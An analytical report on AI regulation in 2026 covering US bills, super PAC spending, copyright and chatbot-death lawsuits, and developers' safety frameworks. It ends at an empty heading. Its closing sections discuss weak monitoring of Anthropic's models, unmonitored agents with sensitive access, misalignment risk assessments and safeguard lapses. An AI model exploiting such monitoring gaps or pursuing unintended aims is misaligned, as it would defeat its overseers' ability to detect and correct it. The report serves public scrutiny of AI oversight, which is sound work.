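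On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone version of the part of the June draft that covers audits and transparency reports. The bill's duties vary with the developer's size, and its sponsors say uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

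### The Senate talks and Anthropic's own bill

Meanwhile, Cruz, Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating in the Senate. People close to the talks, cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* (LaCasse, 2026), said the negotiations owed much to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. The senators' draft combined a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws.

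The talks stalled within three weeks. On 10 September *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar both said that the talks had stopped and that no committee would vote before the November election. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that the parties did not yet agree and that any vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

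According to the news service Newsquawk (2026), the Washington news outlet Punchbowl reported that the three senators had been close to a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The claim comes second-hand from unnamed sources, and senators who failed to agree have a motive to blame somebody else. If it is accurate, a developer that favours regulation held up the leading bill to impose it.

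Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would let the government stop a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would not require model evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The court test would be hard to meet in time, because a government that suspects a model is dangerous seldom knows when the harm will come. It might be able to prove a serious risk but not an imminent one.

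In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed compulsory risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training runs, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He rejected a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can comply with compulsory assessments more easily than a small one. But the waiting period would first bind the leading developers, including Anthropic.

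### Campaign money on both sides

The split among developers carried over into the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, supports light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its large donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) is the source for these figures and puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

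According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

Of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent in the primaries, $21.3 million went to Bores's race for the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, which together slightly exceed Sledge's $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI had expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, yet its president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores, one of the law's two sponsors.

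The networks grew more cautious after that. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, and quotes a campaign finance researcher who thinks the companies had underestimated public dislike of data centres and automation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future reported $34 million in hand in late October and had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. The most it spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Most of the Republicans either network backed in close races also lost.

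The election results are poor evidence that money bought votes in Congress, though spending can influence legislators without deciding elections. Sledge traces the strategy to a cryptocurrency super PAC that built a large fund and used it to punish candidates who supported rules it opposed. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might well decide to leave AI bills to others. Interviews with legislators, or a comparison of their positions before and after June, could test that idea better than the results can.

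### How much of the delay industry explains

Conflict between industries explains what the states passed better than it explains why Congress has passed nothing. In California and New York, developers and investors opposed particular duties, legislators or governors removed many of them, and bills became law. The dispute mostly affected the content of the laws, and it delayed California's by about a year.

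By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted federal transparency rules in principle and wanted some limit on state laws. Disagreements remained over the government's power to block a model and how much state law to displace. Companies took sides on both questions, but the loudest opponents of overriding state laws were safety groups, which don't sell products.

The White House was a separate obstacle because Trump could veto any bill, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he remained opposed to regulation in mid-September. His administration had nevertheless set up voluntary reviews of new models and used export controls against one of Anthropic's, which suggests that it objects less to controlling developers than to a statute governing how it does so. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window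 is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the election.

Rivalry between committees probably matters more in the House. The June draft covers schools, labour statistics, cybersecurity and research, so several committees could each claim a part and hold it up. It would also renew a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. That renewal had already stalled, partly because of political objections to the agency involved, and the same objections could block the bill. Bullock also notes that neither sponsor is senior or seems to have the support of party leaders. The narrower FRONTIER Act avoids some of these problems. In the Senate, the majority leader and the committee chair were both in the negotiations, so neither neglect by leaders nor a dispute between committees easily explains why the talks stopped.

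Delay also has a different effect here than in copyright because of the dispute between states and the federal government. If Congress does nothing, SB 53 stays in force, New York's law starts in January 2027, and other states can copy Illinois. Delay therefore hurts developers who want a single national rule, and it gives safety groups that distrust the federal offer less reason to compromise. Under the war-of-attrition model, the developers should be the ones to raise their offer, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals to put state-style duties into federal law are consistent with that. Investors who oppose both state and federal duties have less to offer. Bills not enacted in this Congress lapse in early January 2027.

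## Courts as a substitute for legislation

Legislators can let a bill lapse, but a judge must decide a valid lawsuit unless the parties settle or drop it. Copyright owners have filed more than 150 suits against AI companies in the United States, by one count cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026). Families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots have also sued.

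### How a lawsuit makes a rule

A court can take up a question, however important, only after somebody suffers a harm for which the law offers a remedy and sues whoever they think caused it. In the United States, the defendant usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would entitle anyone to a remedy. If so, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, which is often the longest stage before trial. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the facts are not in real dispute. Whatever remains goes to trial, and the loser can appeal. The parties may settle at any stage.

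Four American cases show how long these steps take:

| Step | What it can settle | Time since filing |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | Whether the law allows such a claim at all | *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over a teenager's death: 7 months |
| Summary judgment | How the law applies to undisputed facts | *Bartz v. Anthropic*, over books: 10 months; *Kadrey v. Meta*, also over books: almost 2 years; *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, over legal summaries: 4 years and 9 months |
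| Settlement | What the defendant gives these claimants | *Garcia*: 15 months; *Bartz*: about a year to agree, 23 months to final approval |
| Appeal | A rule for the lower courts in one region | *Ross*: 6 years and 4 months |

A party must normally wait for the final judgment before appealing. A judge can send a difficult legal question to an appeals court early, but even this route can be slow. In November 2022, programmers sued Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and OpenAI over an AI coding assistant, arguing among other things that the companies had stripped copyright notices from their code. The trial judge thought the law on notices applied only to identical copies. An appeals court heard argument on that point in February 2026, more than three years after the suit began, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from February 2026* (2026). The answer matters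 a good deal because a claimant can recover $2,500 to $25,000 for each removed notice without proving lost sales.

A trial judge's ruling binds only the parties, though other judges may find it persuasive. A federal appeals court's rulings bind the trial courts in its region, and only the Supreme Court's rulings bind trial courts nationwide. The AI Beacon, an anonymous website that tracks litigation, counted 49 suits against OpenAI by April 2026, 26 of them in the federal courts of Manhattan and northern California. The only appeals ruling so far on AI training and fair use came from the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, so it does not bind the courts in Manhattan or northern California.

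A settlement binds even fewer people. Other companies learn what one defendant paid, but not whether the law would have made it pay.

### American rulings on AI training

The Third Circuit's case began in May 2020. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points of law in each judgment. A startup called Ross Intelligence was building a rival search tool and trained it on memos that drew on those headnotes. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the fair use question to a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that the copying was not fair use, the ABA Journal reported. He acknowledged that the issues were "hard under existing precedent" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal*, 2026) and allowed an early appeal.

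On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld his ruling. Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to written works, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied merger. Under that principle, copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. The objection has some force for headnotes, since an editor has few ways to restate a judge's holding accurately.

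The ruling may have little bearing on chatbots. Ross's tool answered questions by quoting judges' opinions and wrote nothing new, and the court stressed that it was not generative AI. Ross also copied from a direct competitor, while a novelist suing the maker of a chatbot would have to show a less obvious kind of competition. Ross, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, closed in early 2021, more than five years before the appeals court decided whether it had broken the law.

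Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI training in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz*, William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its Claude models on books was fair use. In *Kadrey*, Vince Chhabria held the same for Meta's training of its Llama models. Both thought the training was transformative because it used the books for a different purpose, but they disagreed on two points that could decide later cases.

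Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about which losses count against a developer. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of romance novels, its users publish a flood of new romances that copy no one's text, and a novelist's sales halve. Under Alsup's reasoning, this loss doesn't count against the developer, because copyright does not protect authors from competition by works that copy nothing. Chhabria thought this "market dilution" could count heavily, even decisively, but found that the authors suing Meta had offered no good evidence of it. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, sums up Chhabria's position as saying that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because the plaintiffs' lawyers did a poor job. Chhabria's decision binds only Meta and the thirteen authors who sued. Nobody took an early appeal on fair use, and by July 2026 the court had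 scheduled a trial on other issues.

The judges also disagreed about pirated copies. Chhabria treated Meta's downloading of books from pirate sites as part of the training, and found it fair because the training was fair. Alsup judged Anthropic's downloads separately, and found that saving more than seven million pirated books in a permanent library for any future use was not fair. Two developers that downloaded the same files for the same purpose could therefore get opposite rulings from judges in the same courthouse.

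The largest pending case may deepen the split. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a Manhattan court has combined its suit with those of other publishers and authors. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers now claim rights in 10.8 million works. In January 2026 the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, expected the judge to take up summary judgment in August. The judge had not ruled by early November. Even if a ruling came in December 2026, an appeal as long as Ross's would end in mid-2028, and the Supreme Court might then take the case.

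The White House wants Congress to leave the fair use question to judges, but it is also trying to influence how they rule. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). The brief doesn't bind the judge, but it lets the government argue for the outcome developers prefer without a vote in Congress.

Courts also cannot settle every question that legislators have left open. A judge in an infringement case can decide whether a particular use was fair, but cannot set up a national register of works, fix a levy for the whole industry or order every developer to publish its training data. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that some uses of copyrighted works for training will be fair and others will not, so even a Supreme Court ruling might leave later developers arguing that their facts are different.

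### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial in December 2025 over the pirated library. American copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim damages without proving any loss, from $750 per work up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. For the roughly 482,000 books that eventually qualified, damages could have totaled between about $360 million and $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book.

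Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement on 20 July 2026, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). She rejected objections that the settlement was too small and cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to just over $101 million. By then, copyright owners had filed claims for about 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

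The payment was for acquiring and keeping pirated copies, not for training. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files. It received no licence to train on the books in future, and authors kept the right to sue over anything Claude writes that copies their work. Fewer than 7% of the seven million files led to a payment, partly because some were duplicates and partly because books counted only if their owners had registered them with the Copyright Office in time. An author who had never registered a novel got nothing for it, even if Anthropic had copied it in the same way. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

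Alsup also held that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books and scan them for training. On that view, other developers have a strong reason to buy books, since a second-hand copy costs perhaps $15 and a pirated one risks a $3,000 payment. The novelist receives at most the price of a copy, and nothing if the copy is second-hand.

The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view, and Chhabria has already rejected part of it. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, therefore overstated its authority when she welcomed the settlement's approval by saying that the ruling "remains the law today". The deal gave both sides certainty about past conduct but did not resolve their disagreement about the rule.

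### Britain, Germany and the EU's top court

European courts have focused instead on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, two of them reached opposite conclusions within a week.

Getty Images sued Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London in January 2023. It dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The High Court's ruling on models trained overseas came from its remaining claim, that Stability had imported an infringing copy. Getty lost because the model didn't store its pictures, and it took the point to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal can't decide whether commercial training in Britain is lawful, since Getty no longer argues the training claim. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* is about the appeal's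 limits.

A week after the High Court's decision, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case that GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had brought a year earlier. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost word for word in response to simple requests. The judges held that the model therefore contained copies of them, and that the EU's mining exception did not cover lyrics the model had memorised.

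The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich judges had evidence of a model reproducing lyrics, while the London judge had expert evidence that a different model's parameters held no pictures. A court could follow both by treating a model as a copy of only the few works it can recite. Developers would then need to know in advance which works those are, but testing for every song and article in a training set of billions of items is impractical.

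Making a dataset is a separate act, and German courts have treated it more leniently. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiled links to images and their descriptions for AI training, after it downloaded one of his pictures to check that the description matched. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024, and a higher court upheld the ruling in December 2025.

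The Court of Justice of the European Union could make the law more consistent, because its interpretation binds courts in every member state. It is considering a Hungarian publisher's claim about Google's Gemini chatbot. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright in news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to. Their ruling will not bind Britain, which may end up with a different law on the same product.

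### Deaths of chatbot users

Copyright owners can often show which file a company copied. A family that blames a chatbot for a death has a harder task, because it must show that the system's design was at fault and contributed to the death.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, along with Google, which had close ties to it. The companies argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech.

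They also disputed that the service was a product. This matters because strict liability applies to defective products, and American courts have usually refused to extend it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability law covered the book's paper and binding but not its contents.

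In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas a character expressed. A claim that the company failed to check users' ages concerns design, while a claim that a character gave bad advice would probably concern ideas. The distinction is hard to maintain when a system's design determines what it is likely to say.

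No court tested that line. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google told judges they had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, Texas and New York. They did not disclose the terms. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, and the settlement ended the case that had progressed furthest on the question.

| Case | Death or harm alleged | Filed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* (Florida) | Son aged 14, Character.AI | October 2024 | Most claims survived, May 2025; agreement to settle, January 2026 |
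| Peralta family (Colorado) | Daughter aged 13, Character.AI | September 2025 | Agreement to settle, January 2026 |
| *Raine* (California) | Son aged 16, ChatGPT | August 2025 | No ruling on the merits by April 2026 |
| *Shamblin* and *Lacey* (California) | Men aged 23 and 17, ChatGPT | November 2025 | No ruling on the merits by April 2026 |

OpenAI denies causing Adam Raine's death and has argued that he got around its safeguards and broke its terms of use. By The AI Beacon's count, none of the 49 suits against the company had ended in a ruling on the merits. That is weak evidence about any one case, but it fits the pattern elsewhere.

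One sentence of federal legislation could settle whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Democratic senator Dick Durbin and Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products under federal law.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it was bankrupt. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) notes the lawsuits over the deaths of young users, though the company may have failed for several reasons. It announced that a buyer won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

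When a company goes bankrupt, American law halts most private suits against it, and people with injury claims join its other unsecured creditors behind secured lenders. Ten families with claims of $10 million each would recover 32 cents on the dollar if they received the entire sale price, but in practice other creditors and lawyers take their share first. Families could still pursue claims against Google, but they would have to show that it was also responsible.

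### The case for doing less

Dickinson would leave disputes like these to general law. He begins with the history of new technologies, from the printing press to the elevator, comic books and video games, which have tended to produce wonder, then fear, then legislation. He compares the fear to a moral panic, in which the public response outgrows the danger.

On this account, general law lasts because it describes conduct. A false statement that ruins someone's reputation can be defamation whether it came from a newspaper or a language model. Each court ruling is also narrow, so a mistake does less damage and a later court can correct it.

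Dickinson also thinks general rules are fairer, because they apply to everyone, including people the government dislikes, while officials with power over one industry can choose which firms to pursue. When formal rulemaking becomes too slow, agencies fall back on guidance and informal pressure, which the public can't easily see or challenge. He accepts some new legislation but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general".

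Parts of the record support him. The Third Circuit called the Ross dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Judges applied the old categories of speech and product to chatbots without waiting for Congress. Passing a statute doesn't avoid litigation either. xAI sued Colorado before the state's law had taken effect.

Judges can lack information too, just as Dickinson says legislators do, because they see what the parties put in front of them. In *Kadrey*, Meta won partly because the authors' lawyers had not gathered evidence on the effect that Judge Chhabria thought most important. A regulator in his position could have commissioned a study.

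### Harms with a victim who can sue

General law has worked reasonably well where a known victim has lost something to a known company. Without any AI statute, authors obtained $1.5 billion and several bereaved families obtained settlements, both within about two years of suing.

The authors' success also depended on Congress, which had set damages of $750 to $150,000 per work and so spared authors from having to prove how many sales they had lost to one pirated file. Without that provision, they would have had little to threaten Anthropic with. A rejected job applicant such as Marta has no comparable entitlement in most places. General law therefore works best for victims to whom legislators have already given access to evidence or fixed damages, which is an argument for giving others the same tools. A right to see the relevant records would be modest and general enough to meet Dickinson's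 own standard.

The delay is also a bigger problem than the table of dates suggests. While *Ross* moved through the courts, the technology changed from search tools to chatbots, but the ruling addressed search tools. Dickinson worries that statutes fix rules for outdated technology, and appeals courts can do the same.

### Harms spread across many people

If a chatbot gave two million people slightly wrong tax advice that cost each of them $20, the total loss would be $40 million, but nobody would pay a lawyer to recover $20. American law lets people combine similar claims in a class action, as book authors did when they sued Anthropic. They had an unusual advantage because the pirated library came with a list of titles that showed who belonged to the class. Most of the taxpayers, by contrast, would never learn that the advice was wrong.

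Other harms affect the public as a whole. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) describes generative AI as the next step after search engines and social media. Each moved control over information to a few global companies and away from local institutions that people trusted to sort reliable claims from unreliable ones. Personalised chatbots may narrow what each person hears still further. If public debate gets worse as a result, no single citizen has suffered the distinct injury needed to sue in an American federal court.

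Abiri's argument also counts against many of the statutes governments have postponed. He thinks laws built around measurable risks, such as the EU's AI Act, miss this harm too. He would rather change companies' incentives, for instance through competition law or a duty to act in users' interests.

Dickinson's serious reply is that harms to society at large are the easiest to imagine and the hardest to verify. Earlier generations, for example, feared what novels and comic books would do to the young. But the reply fails for measurable diffuse harms, such as bias in recruitment software. Courts cannot act on that bias until someone with access to the employer's records looks for it and is willing to sue.

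### Disasters nobody could pay for

Lawsuits deter carelessness by making the careless party pay, so the deterrent is limited by what that party owns. If a developer worth $20 billion runs a system with a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected harm to the public is $5 billion a year. The developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million a year.

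Suppose a precaution costing $500 million a year would halve the risk. It would save the public $2.5 billion a year in expected harm but save the developer only $100 million, so a developer guided only by liability would not buy it. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Character.AI's sale shows how little money can be available for damages, even from a firm that investors had recently valued at more than $1 billion.

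Case-by-case learning also fails for catastrophic harm, because courts improve a rule by seeing many small accidents, and a first catastrophe may come without any. Judges can order a company to stop before harm occurs, but they generally require proof that the harm is imminent, which also weakens the court test in Anthropic's draft bill. The AI problems Dickinson discusses, including defamation, manipulative design and deepfakes, do not raise this difficulty, because a defendant can usually pay for the damage and keep operating.

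Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts add punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, when a smaller accident reveals that the same failure could have caused a disaster. If an accident did $10 million of damage but had a one in a thousand chance of doing $500 billion, the court would add $500 million for the risk that the company had imposed on everyone else. A large developer could pay that, and would have a reason to prevent the next near miss. Judges and juries would have to estimate the odds of an event that has never happened, using evidence that the company mostly controls. Many American states also allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so the proposal would probably need a statute there.

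## Safety rules that developers write for themselves

Judges can rarely stop a dangerous AI system before it does harm, and most legislatures have passed no law that would. Developers have partly filled the gap by publishing safety frameworks, in which a company sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

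### From test to decision

A framework starts from an ability a model might have, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. The company picks tests for that ability and sets a threshold. For example, it might ask two groups of volunteers to plan the production of a pathogen, one with only the internet and the other with the model too. If the first group gets a quarter of the steps right and the second gets half, the group with the model has scored twice as high. The company should have decided beforehand whether doubling the score crosses the threshold.

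Crossing it is supposed to trigger safeguards, which usually include filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters. Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

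The people who apply these rules work for the companies that wrote them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a model may go ahead. At OpenAI, the leadership decides after a group of staff advises it.

Companies also rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on changed thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company that finds a threshold badly designed should change it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the new threshold is better or just more convenient for the company.

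### If a rival goes ahead

Safeguards take time and money, so a company that adds them may lose ground to one that does not. The three leading developers have each dealt with this in writing:

| Developer | What it may do if a rival goes ahead without similar safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Continue, because it no longer promises to stop on its own | TIME reported that it would still delay if its leaders thought it led the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant |
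| OpenAI (April 2025) | Relax its own requirements | It must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that severe harm will not become meaningfully more likely, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Hold back from adopting some safeguards | It describes them as recommendations for the whole industry, and its own adoption may depend on what others do |

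OpenAI set itself the most demanding conditions, but it also judges whether it has met them. Anthropic's condition applies only to a clear leader, so if three companies were level, a promise of this kind would bind none of them.

Companies that would all prefer to pause may still carry on. Suppose each of three developers is willing to pause only if it is at least 70% sure that both rivals will too. If each thinks any one rival has an 80% chance of pausing, and that the rivals decide independently, the chance that both will pause is 64%. That is below 70%, so all three carry on. A law requiring all three to pause would remove the doubt.

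### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that promise.

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its influence, as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. The company also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risk that Anthropic had hoped for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases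 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member described the change as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

That argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and careless. A company with a two-month lead would lose it by pausing for three months. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, when it already had competitors. A promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that disadvantage grew.

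Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation. This suggests that deferral can weaken the arrangements that stand in for law. While governments postponed binding rules, the company dropped a burdensome promise rather than be the only one to keep it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the company's promise to stop with recommendations to the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything, which goes too far because a company can keep a promise to publish reports even after abandoning a promise to stop. But nobody outside Anthropic could make it keep either promise.

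### How well companies keep their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises that the US government obtained from 2023 onwards, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric for each promise and looked for public evidence that each company had kept it. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. For protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

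The scores depend as much on what companies disclose as on what they do, so a company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would get no credit. The low average is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check the promises than that companies broke them.

The promises themselves can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, so a company could keep all its promises and still fall far short of the criteria. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The paper also found that companies generally did not specify a capability level at which they would pause development, so Anthropic's promise, though vague, was unusual.

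Neither method would have caught a lapse at Anthropic. The company began releasing models with filters against biological weapons work in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on its contractors' chats, about 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are probably less likely than strangers to be planning an attack, which limits the danger. But anyone grading Anthropic on its public documents during those eleven months would have given it credit for the filters.

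Anthropic itself disclosed the lapse in its August risk report, a type of document that the February policy introduced. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions from the August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The reports have given the public information that the old promise to pause would not have produced.

SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, was in force for the last months of the lapse. Whether California could seek a penalty would depend on which of Anthropic's documents counts as its framework. Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, criticises for containing no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Calvin's complaints and Amodei's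 reply, which defends both the separate framework and the February changes as necessary for flexibility. If a company can meet its legal duty with the weaker of two documents, the law does not require it to follow the stronger one.

### What outside reviewers could see

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. Anthropic's February report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, because the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

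In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". On 20 October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

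They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. A conclusion that rests on the limits of current models becomes less reliable as models get stronger.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

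Access improved that month. Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks, and tools and systems close to those of its own risk assessors, and it had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. It could still remove confidential material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could state its conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers had to trust its judgement of the redacted evidence.

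Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what readers of the public documents could miss. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said the true figure could plausibly be above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public wording was accurate as a central estimate but hid how close the company was to doubling its research speed.

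In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator with legal authority could have required the company to act as though they had, but METR could only publish its opinion.

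### A six-week delay

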